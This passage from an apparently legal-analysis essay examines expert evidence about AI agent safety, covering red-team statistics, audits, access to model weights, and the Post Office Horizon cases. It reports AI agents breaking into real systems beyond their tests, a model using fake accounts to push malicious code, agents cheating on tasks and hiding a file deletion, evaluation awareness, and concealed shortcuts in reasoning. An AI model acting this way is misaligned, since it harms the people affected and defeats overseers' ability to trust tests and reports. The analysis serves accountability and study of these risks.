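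The field accepts that the problem exists. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The field has no comparable agreement on how to correct a score for the problem. An expert in the bank case could therefore say with some confidence that a careful developer would have checked whether the agent recognised its tests, but might struggle to say what the score would have been if the agent had not recognised them.

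### What a clean red-team result proves

Suppose the company's red team made 3,000 attempts to get the agent to break into an account, and all of them failed. If each attempt was independent and had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of a clean result was:

(1 − p)^3,000

The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 percent when the true failure rate is about 0.1 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the result leaves open a failure rate of up to about 0.1 percent. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, dividing 3 by the number of attempts without a failure. In a million similar conversations, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 failures.

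| Clean attempts | Highest failure rate left open, at 95% confidence | Failures in a million similar conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number of failures could be zero. The company's lawyer would be right to object if the account holders' expert told the jury to expect 1,000 break-ins. But the company's expert couldn't say that 3,000 clean attempts showed the agent would not break into accounts, because a product with a million users can fail many times even at a rate too low for the red team to detect.

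Failures this rare have occurred in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* reports that the company found three incidents, spanning six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a test of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12 percent chance of including such a run.

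### When the attempts are not a fair sample

The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what the agent will encounter in use, but red-team attempts often meet neither condition. If the red team tried only 100 different ideas in 30 wordings each, and the wordings of one idea tended to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts would provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. The result would not rule out a failure rate of about 3 percent.

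The result is similarly weaker if the agent recognised that it was being tested. If it recognised 43 percent of the 3,000 attempts as tests, the expert might discard those and rely on the other 1,710, which would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.18 percent. Even that figure might be too low, because the agent could have recognised the tests most easily where the incentive to misbehave was strongest.

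More attempts can't make up for a situation that was never tested. If the red team never connected the agent to a banking site, a million clean attempts would give almost no evidence of how it behaves on one. In August 2026 AISI reported tests in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. The difference between one run in five and one in 23,500 doesn't show how much internet access mattered, since the models and tasks also differed. But it should make a court wary of any failure rate that an expert quotes without describing the setting.

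People who attack a model on purpose look for the rare request that works and then repeat it or pass it on, so a weakness that ordinary users almost never trigger by accident can become common within days. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public red-teaming contests, gives some idea of how determined people can be. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a relaunched version offers $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts.

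Only 1,179 of those people, about a quarter, broke anything. The average contestant made more than 1,200 attempts, and even the hardest model broke in 0.3 percent of attempts. If all attempts were equally likely to work, someone who made the average number of attempts against that model would have had about a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Many contestants probably gave up early, but differences in skill must also be large. A clean result from an unskilled red team may therefore reflect the team's lack of skill more than the model's safety. A court should ask what else the team had tested and how often it had succeeded before relying on such a result.

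Tests of a single agent may also fail to predict what several agents do together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the cheating rate reached 94 percent when the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An expert who had tested the company's agent only by itself would have a poor basis for an opinion about an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved hundreds of agents.

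### The same tests on different models

Comparing models avoids some of these difficulties, because a flaw in a test may affect every model tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary work tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

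| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

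Differences this large are useful to a claimant. If the company's agent cheated in half of its runs and a rival's in fewer than one in a hundred, an expert could say that a much lower rate was technically possible. The expert would still have to show that it was possible when the company released its agent, since the rival's might have come out later, and that the safer agent did the work about as well. A court would also want evidence that agents that cheat more on office tasks break into banks more often.

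Other specialists can't fully reproduce the results because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, with good reason, since published items could leak into training data. In a lawsuit, the judge could order the items disclosed in confidence to the other side's expert. Without such an order, the company challenged with the figures could fairly complain that nobody could check them.

### Whether alignment training worked

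A developer can also argue that it trained the agent not to misbehave. An expert can test this by comparing the agent's behaviour before and after the training. But the training may change the signs of misbehaviour that the expert looks for without stopping the misbehaviour.

This happened by accident at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to this written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, and an expert with only that figure might have told a jury that the training had worked. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

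Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A court should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the same signs it later used to check the model. An outside expert may have trouble finding out, since several developers show users only a summary of the reasoning.

Training can also affect how a model responds to tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

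Experts may disagree on this point even when they have the same records. AISI and Anthropic both investigated the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people, in one case by using fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were better at recognising tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A jury would care which explanation was right, because an improvement that comes from recognising tests may disappear when the agent reaches a real bank.

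It is therefore hard to argue that alignment methods have a known error rate. Specialists accept that training changes how models behave, and anyone with access to a model from before and after training can measure a change on a particular test. But specialists have no accepted way to calculate how much of that change will persist in situations the test did not cover.

### A developer's assessment of itself

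After an incident, the fullest account of what a model did often comes from its developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

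In the assessment, the company is unusually candid about its own mistakes. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access. It discovered that group in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

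A lawyer could ask how many incidents such a search would miss. The search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still do that about one time in twenty. The company also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they were not an independent check. It could get a better estimate of the error rate by having someone else hide a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found. A lawyer could also ask whether Claude, when reviewing other Claude models' conduct, might share their blind spots.

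American evidence rules would treat such a report differently depending on who offered it. The account holders could use the company's own statements against it, because federal rules do not classify an opponent's statements as hearsay. If the company offered the report to prove that its agent had concealed nothing, the report would face the same hearsay objection as an outside review.

The admissions in these documents may matter more than the conclusions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says it had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. The page also lists improvements made since the incidents, but federal rules generally bar a claimant from using such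 changes to prove negligence. The rules would not bar the earlier reports, which could show what the company knew beforehand.

### Opinions the evidence can support

An expert could fairly rely on these methods for some, but not all, of the opinions likely to come up in the bank case.

| Opinion | Evidence the expert would need | Can current methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The company omitted a known test" | The company's records and publications from before the release | Yes |
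| "The company ignored this warning" | The warning, proof of who received it and a record of what they did | Yes |
| "200 clean runs could not rule out a 1 percent failure rate" | The number of runs and how the company chose them | Yes |
| "This attack works on the released agent" | A logged demonstration on the same version | Yes |
| "Another month of testing would probably have exposed the break-ins" | Repeated runs of tests that were available at the time | Sometimes |
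| "The model was safe" | Results from every important situation it might meet | No |
| "The probability of catastrophe was 2 percent" | A forecasting method with a record of accuracy on similar events | No |

The opinions about omissions and warnings are easier to defend because they rest mostly on comparing records. An expert can show that researchers had described a test before the company released its agent, explain what the test does and confirm that the company's files contain no sign of it. The expert then only has to prove that a competent developer would have learned something important from the test, even if it doesn't predict real behaviour perfectly.

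Some lapses need hardly any technical interpretation. Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The dates alone prove the delay, but an expert would need internal records before saying that Google tested late.

A published description of a fault shows that the developer knew of it, but the developer may have tried to fix it and failed, or decided that a safeguard made it tolerable. An expert who has not checked for either possibility should say only that the developer received a warning, not that it "ignored" one.

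The opinion that "the model was safe" goes well beyond any of the test results described here. The company's expert could say that the agent did not break into an account in 3,000 attempts with certain tools and instructions. Concluding from this that the agent was safe in general would leave the kind of gap between data and opinion that led to exclusion in *Joiner*. The account holders' expert could accept the same results and testify that the company could not know from them whether the agent was safe with real banks. That opinion is much easier to support because it relies only on the known limits of the tests.

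### Numbers for catastrophe

A numerical probability of catastrophe is even harder to defend, as what happened to Stuart Russell's fourth opinion suggests. A weather forecaster who predicts a 2 percent chance of a storm on many days can check whether storms occurred on about 2 percent of them. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way, because no comparable series of events exists.

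Experts sometimes build such a number from smaller estimates. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, a 25 percent chance that safeguards then fail to stop it, and a 40 percent chance that the resulting harm is catastrophic. Multiplying the three gives 2 percent. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.25 to 16 percent. The calculation is useful because it shows the expert's assumptions, but those assumptions may still be inaccurate.

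Developers often use words instead. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this, each concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could weaken more than one of these arguments at once. A court would need to hear how far they depend on each other, because the evidence about cot deaths at Sally Clark's trial went wrong by treating the deaths as independent.

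Outside specialists Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from the company's document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. A judge can use such a review to assess whether the report's reasoning is coherent, but not to confirm the test results on which that reasoning depends.

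None of this means the risk of catastrophe is low. An expert could still explain how a catastrophe might happen, which steps researchers have observed in tests, and which safeguards the developer left out.

### Experience in a young field

A lawyer calling a red-teamer as an expert would reply that much of this requires the wrong kind of proof. *Kumho Tire* lets a judge admit an opinion based on skill and experience, and courts hear builders and mechanics who have never published an error rate. A red-teamer who has successfully attacked dozens of AI agents may see at once that the company's team never tried an obvious attack.

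The value of an expert's experience depends partly on how the expert acquired it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust it when the expert's surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to find out which past judgments were right. Red-teamers get this feedback within minutes when they judge whether an attack will work. They rarely get it when they judge that a model is safe to release, because a failure that would show they were wrong may happen months later, while someone else is using the model, or may never happen.

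Experience in this field is also short. Gray Swan has run its contests only since September 2024. Few people can have spent more than a few years testing agents that act on computers by themselves, and those agents have changed greatly. Someone who learned to trick chatbots in 2023 may know a lot about disguising a request but little about how an agent behaves after six hours of unsupervised work. Even in *Kumho Tire*, where the tyre analyst's trade had examined failed tyres for decades, the court excluded his testimony.

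A judge can check an individual expert even though the field is young. A contest record shows how often a red-teamer has broken models that other people could not. The judge could also ask for a blind trial before the hearing, in which the expert reads the test plans for 20 agents and predicts which ones later did harm. An expert who did no better than chance could still demonstrate an attack to the jury, but the judge would have good reason to exclude the expert's opinion that another month of testing would have caught the fault.

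## Whether independent experts can be found and given access

A judge can check a red-teamer's record only if someone finds a red-teamer willing to testify. Most of the people who know best how leading developers test their models work for those developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models at the end of 2025. More than 100 of them were technical staff at AISI, the British government institute. METR had about 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

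### Who could testify

University researchers don't depend on a developer for their salary, though some receive grants or free computing from one. Most have had only the access any customer has, so they know little about what happens inside a company before release. Some have also taken public positions. In March 2023, Russell and Musk both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Signing such a letter doesn't disqualify a witness, but an opposing lawyer can use it to suggest bias.

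Staff at evaluation organisations know more about unreleased models, but Brundage and colleagues point out that these organisations rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. If someone from METR testified that a developer had been careless, METR might lose access to that developer's next model. The account holders could not easily force an unwilling evaluator to give an opinion. Federal rules let a judge cancel a subpoena for the opinion of an expert whom neither side has hired, unless the party seeking it shows a substantial need and pays the expert a reasonable fee.

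Government institutes have no commercial stake in the outcome, but US agencies can generally forbid their staff to testify in private lawsuits, under rules that the Supreme Court upheld in 1951. The limits are stricter in aviation, where Congress bars people suing over a crash from using the official investigators' conclusions, and the investigators may testify only about facts. AISI also depends on companies' cooperation, so it would have reason to want a similar rule.

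Former employees know a developer's procedures first-hand. But many specialists hold shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that former staff may be unable to sell theirs quickly while a company is private. Confidentiality agreements generally can't stop a witness from answering a court's questions about what happened, but a judge may disqualify an expert who learned the other side's relevant secrets in confidence. The account holders might therefore call a former engineer to describe the company's testing and hire someone else to give an opinion on it.

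The shortage is less serious for some opinions than for others. Any competent statistician can explain what 200 clean runs prove. Skill at attacking models is also fairly widespread, as Gray Swan's November contest showed. It is much harder to find someone who can say whether a company tested less than other careful developers do, because only people who have seen inside several developers know how much those developers test.

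### What an expert costs

At Russell's rate of $5,000 an hour, 100 hours of work would cost $500,000. An account holder who had lost $20,000 would spend that much on four hours. Russell is unusually eminent, and most American experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour, but examining a developer's procedures takes a long time whoever does it. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic outside audit, lasting several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. An expert studying a single incident might need less time but would do much of the same work.

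In the US, the claimants' lawyers usually pay the expert and recover the money if they win. Professional rules forbid offering the expert a share of the award, so the lawyers have to risk their own money. If 1,000 account holders sued together, a bill of $500,000 would come to $500 each, but few lawyers would spend $500,000 on a case about one person's stolen savings. The company being sued can have its own engineers do much of the analysis.

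### Who has testified so far

Russell was the only expert Musk called to address AI technology directly in his lawsuit against OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, and that lawsuit was about a charity's mission. The nearest example in an injury case is Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who testified against Tesla in a 2025 Florida trial over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

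As of early December 2026, no AI safety expert appears to have testified at a trial over harm from a general-purpose model. This is partly because the lawsuits are new, and people are still filing them. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported one in November, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan to murder her husband. Federal rules don't normally require a party to name its experts until 90 days before trial, and cases that settle may never reach that point. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, has advised lawyers for families suing chatbot companies, but advisers don't have to answer the other side's questions in court, as expert witnesses do.

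### What an expert needs to see

An expert in the bank case would need several kinds of material, nearly all of which the company holds.

| Material | What it could show | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as released, with its instructions, tools and filters | Whether it breaks into accounts under the same conditions | The expert may test a version that the company has since fixed |
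| Logs of the break-ins | What the user asked for and what the agent did | The expert has to guess what set the agent off |
| All internal test results | Whether the behaviour had appeared before release | The expert sees only the tests the company chose to publish |
| Training records | Whether training had rewarded similar shortcuts | The expert may not be able to explain why the agent misbehaved |
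| Warnings, meeting notes and release decisions | Who knew about the risk and why they went ahead | The expert can show that the risk was detectable, but not that anyone knew of it |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes the last three kinds of material as "outside-the-box" access, which it distinguishes from access to the model itself. A tester with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access extends to everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

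White-box access allows much stronger tests. An expert can calculate how a small change to the agent's input would alter the probability of a break-in, then use the results to find an attack that guessing might never uncover. The expert can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a harmful ability that doesn't show in its normal behaviour. White-box access would also help the expert check whether the agent behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

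*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, and because it can be used on a system of any design. Such evidence matters in court because, if an expert could make the agent break into an account only by manipulating its internals, the company would reply that no customer could have done so.

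However, black-box testing through a public website is much weaker than black-box testing of a preserved copy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that request limits may prevent statistically significant results. An expert allowed 50 runs a day would need 60 days to complete 3,000. Brundage and colleagues add that companies sometimes, without telling the tester, update a model during an outside test or switch to a weaker version when demand is high.

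Outside evaluators' access had improved only slightly by the end of 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, most still had the same access as ordinary users. They rarely, if ever, saw training data, a model's internals or even basic records of its training. These evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, but an American judge can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and European judges can do the same under the new product liability rules. An expert in a lawsuit could therefore see more than almost any outside evaluator has.

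For a negligence claim, the company's records will often be more useful than the model's internals, because they show what the company knew and did.

### Keeping the model that did the harm

By the time of a trial, the company may have changed or withdrawn the agent several times. Keeping a copy of the model's weights is cheap, since a trillion weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To recreate the agent, the expert would also need its instructions, tools, filters and settings from the day of the break-ins. Even then, the agent might act differently on each run, so the expert could measure how often it breaks into accounts but could not simply replay what happened.

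Logs are easier to lose, because companies routinely delete them to save money and protect privacy. In the US, a company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses irreplaceable electronic records, a federal judge can take steps to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can also tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

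That duty may start too late for the account holders, who might take months to learn that an AI agent emptied their accounts, and longer to find out whose agent it was. As soon as they know, their lawyer should write to the company, listing the logs and the version of the agent it must keep.

In the Florida case, Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash, but a specialist working for the claimants later recovered it from the car's computer. People harmed by an AI agent will usually have no such computer to examine, because the agent runs on the developer's machines.

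Courts have already ordered an AI company to keep and disclose logs. In 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright claim against OpenAI told the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that lasted about four months. The company later had to hand over 20 million conversations. Other people's privacy did not prevent this disclosure, but identifying details were removed to protect it.

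### State v. Pickett

A developer would also object that its models and methods are trade secrets. A New Jersey appeals court considered a trade-secret objection in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had linked Pickett to a fatal shooting partly through TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. His lawyers wanted their expert to examine the program's source code.

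TrueAllele's co-founder, Mark Perlin, was also the prosecution's expert. He said the code had about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. His company offered to let the defence expert read it on a computer it supplied, under supervision and video surveillance. The expert could take notes only by hand and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the agreement. The defence expert replied that he needed to run the code and discuss it with specialists in other fields.

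The trial judge refused to order fuller access, but the appeals court reversed and held that Pickett could have the code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant who asks for such access must show a particular need. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the company's secrets; and any other relevant facts.

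The court relied partly on errors in rival programs. Outside experts read the code of one program, used by New York City's medical examiner, and found that it removed some data from its calculations without notifying the user. The evidence about another, STRmix, was more mixed. The court accepted that testing had first revealed STRmix's errors, and STRmix (2021) complained that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about the program.

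*Pickett* does not bind courts outside New Jersey, and it rested on a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial, which the account holders don't have. In other ways, the account holders have a stronger case for access. TrueAllele was only a tool for analysing evidence, whereas the company's agent caused the harm. American civil courts have also long used protective orders for trade secrets.

The greater difficulty is that a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, has no equivalent of readable source code. The New York program contained a line that removed a row of data when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. An expert could find that line, understand it and show it to a judge. The bank agent has no such line, because its developer's readable code mostly controls how the model trains and runs, while the model's behaviour comes from its weights. An order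 for "the source code" could therefore leave out the most important evidence. The expert would need a working copy of the model to run thousands of times and perhaps alter.

Weights also need more protection than most code, because anyone who copies them has the model. A judge could let the expert run tests on the company's machines but not copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The company should not be able to see which tests the expert runs, because that would reveal the other side's strategy. Brundage and colleagues say technology that protects both sides has been tried with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

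An expert who relies on the developer's machines can also lose work. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased search results that The New York Times's team had saved on a machine OpenAI had provided for inspecting training data. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested. A protective order should therefore let the expert keep a separate, secure copy of the test results.

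### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

Two state laws will give claimants some evidence before they sue. One, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets from these documents but must keep the full versions for five years, so a claimant's lawyer can ask for them. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework.

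The law would help less in the bank case than in a disaster. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The $1 billion break-in described earlier would be right at the threshold, and thefts from a few hundred accounts would be far below it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the public cannot obtain those reports under California's public records law. A claimant could still ask a judge to order the company to produce its copy.

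New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that legislators first passed would also have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which is almost exactly what an expert needs. But the governor agreed to sign the act in exchange for amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

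Kierans and colleagues want much fuller records than these laws require. They cite aviation software, whose makers must document their work and keep it traceable throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. They argue that such records would also reduce the legal exposure of responsible developers, but careless developers would have less reason to welcome them.

### Whether a developer's auditor can testify

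Outside auditors may soon know more about developers' procedures than any other independent specialists. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House that each will hire one by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the bank case. But the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

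US courts would not exclude an auditor merely because the developer had paid for the audit, since parties pay almost all experts. The jury would hear about the payment and could discount the auditor's opinion. English judges expect experts to be impartial, but they can hear one with a financial connection to a party if the expert discloses it and they are satisfied that the opinion is independent. An auditor would at least be more independent of the developer than the developer's own engineer, the kind of expert British prosecutors used in the Post Office's Horizon cases.

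An auditor who examined the agent before release would also have made the original findings without hindsight. But if the auditor approved the agent and it then robbed people, the auditor would be defending their own work as well as the company's.

The more serious problem is the auditor's hope of future business. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but that an auditor may still soften criticism to keep a client. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that earned all its income equally from the six companies would get nearly 17 percent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest exploring other sources of payment, such as insurers, who lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. The paper's authors include Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about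 liability, though not every author endorses every claim.

A judge or opposing lawyer should also ask how much the auditor saw. In the most basic kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor largely trusts what the company says and could not detect deliberate concealment. Such an auditor could testify that the agent passed certain tests over three weeks, but not that the company had disclosed every warning.

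The account holders may want the auditor's files more than the auditor's opinion. A developer might try to keep the files confidential by having its lawyers commission the audit. Capital One tried something similar after its 2019 data breach, but a federal court ordered it to hand over the outside investigators' report because the company would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. A developer that had publicly promised the White House an audit would struggle to argue that it hired the auditor only to prepare for a lawsuit.

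## How courts have handled complex software and AI so far

English courts have judged the same accounting system with and without its supplier's internal files, and reached opposite conclusions. Fujitsu supplied the system, Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each transaction and counted their cash, and Horizon calculated how much cash should have been there. If the count fell short, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted.

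The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Horizon software. Every disputed case raised the same technical question of whether money had gone missing or the software had created a false shortfall.

The Horizon software could create a false shortfall. In 2015 someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so they pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu traced more than 100 similar incidents from the previous five years.

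### Seema Misra and Lee Castleton

In October 2010, the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways in which Horizon might go wrong, but he had not seen Fujitsu's full records of known faults. The Post Office called Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who had inside knowledge of the system. The jury heard both men and convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

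Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a fault that affected about 60 branches. Their notes included a warning that the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The jury heard nothing about it. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had known of faults and failed to disclose them, in breach of his duty as an expert. Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained that duty to him.

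A civil judge had already made the same mistake. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of roughly £25,000, and he had to represent himself. In January 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects". The court ordered Castleton to repay the shortfall and pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

### Coyne, Worden and the error logs

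Alan Bates and 554 other claimants, most of them subpostmasters, then sued the Post Office together. The judge, Peter Fraser, held one trial about their contracts and another about the computer system. For the second trial, he allowed each side one IT expert, Jason Coyne for the claimants and Robert Worden for the Post Office (High Court, 2019).

The Post Office had resisted handing over Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers described faults and workarounds. Its lawyers had called the log a red herring. The claimants eventually obtained thousands of entries, along with the tickets engineers opened when branches reported problems. Coyne searched this material for faults that had changed branch accounts. Lawyers on both sides could then question the experts about particular incidents. On 13 June 2019, according to the transcript in Opus 2's *Horizons Issues* (2019), the Post Office's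 barrister gave the judge a bundle of entries that had come up during Coyne's testimony.

The logs narrowed the dispute between the experts, who agreed in a joint statement that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 faults that caused lasting errors in branch accounts. They still disagreed about how much those faults mattered. Worden calculated that faults could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses because Horizon had handled so many transactions, but Fraser rejected the calculation.

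Such an argument can mislead even when its arithmetic is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each produced monthly accounts for ten years, making 1.2 million sets, and that a fault created a large false shortfall in one set out of every 10,000. The system would be right 99.99 percent of the time and would still have produced 120 false shortfalls. If theft caused another 120, half of the people with large shortfalls would be innocent. The Post Office prosecuted people because their branches had shortfalls, so a court needed to know how many shortfalls came from faults, and it couldn't work that out from the system's overall reliability.

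In December 2019 Fraser found that the older version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Other specialists can check how he chose between Coyne and Worden because his High Court judgment has about 140 numbered paragraphs on the expert evidence, whereas Misra's jury gave no reasons.

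The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". Parliament quashed most of the other convictions by a single Act in May 2024, but it did not cover prosecutions brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department brought about 100 prosecutions, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), and in July 2026 it was still being criticised for delays in reviewing them.

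Some people waited many years for their convictions to be overturned. In a debate collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish described a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998. She received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026.

### What changed between the trials

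| | Castleton, 2007 | Misra, 2010 | Bates, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Judge | Jury | Judge |
| Did an IT expert challenge Horizon? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the challenger have the error logs? | No | Not in full | Thousands of entries |
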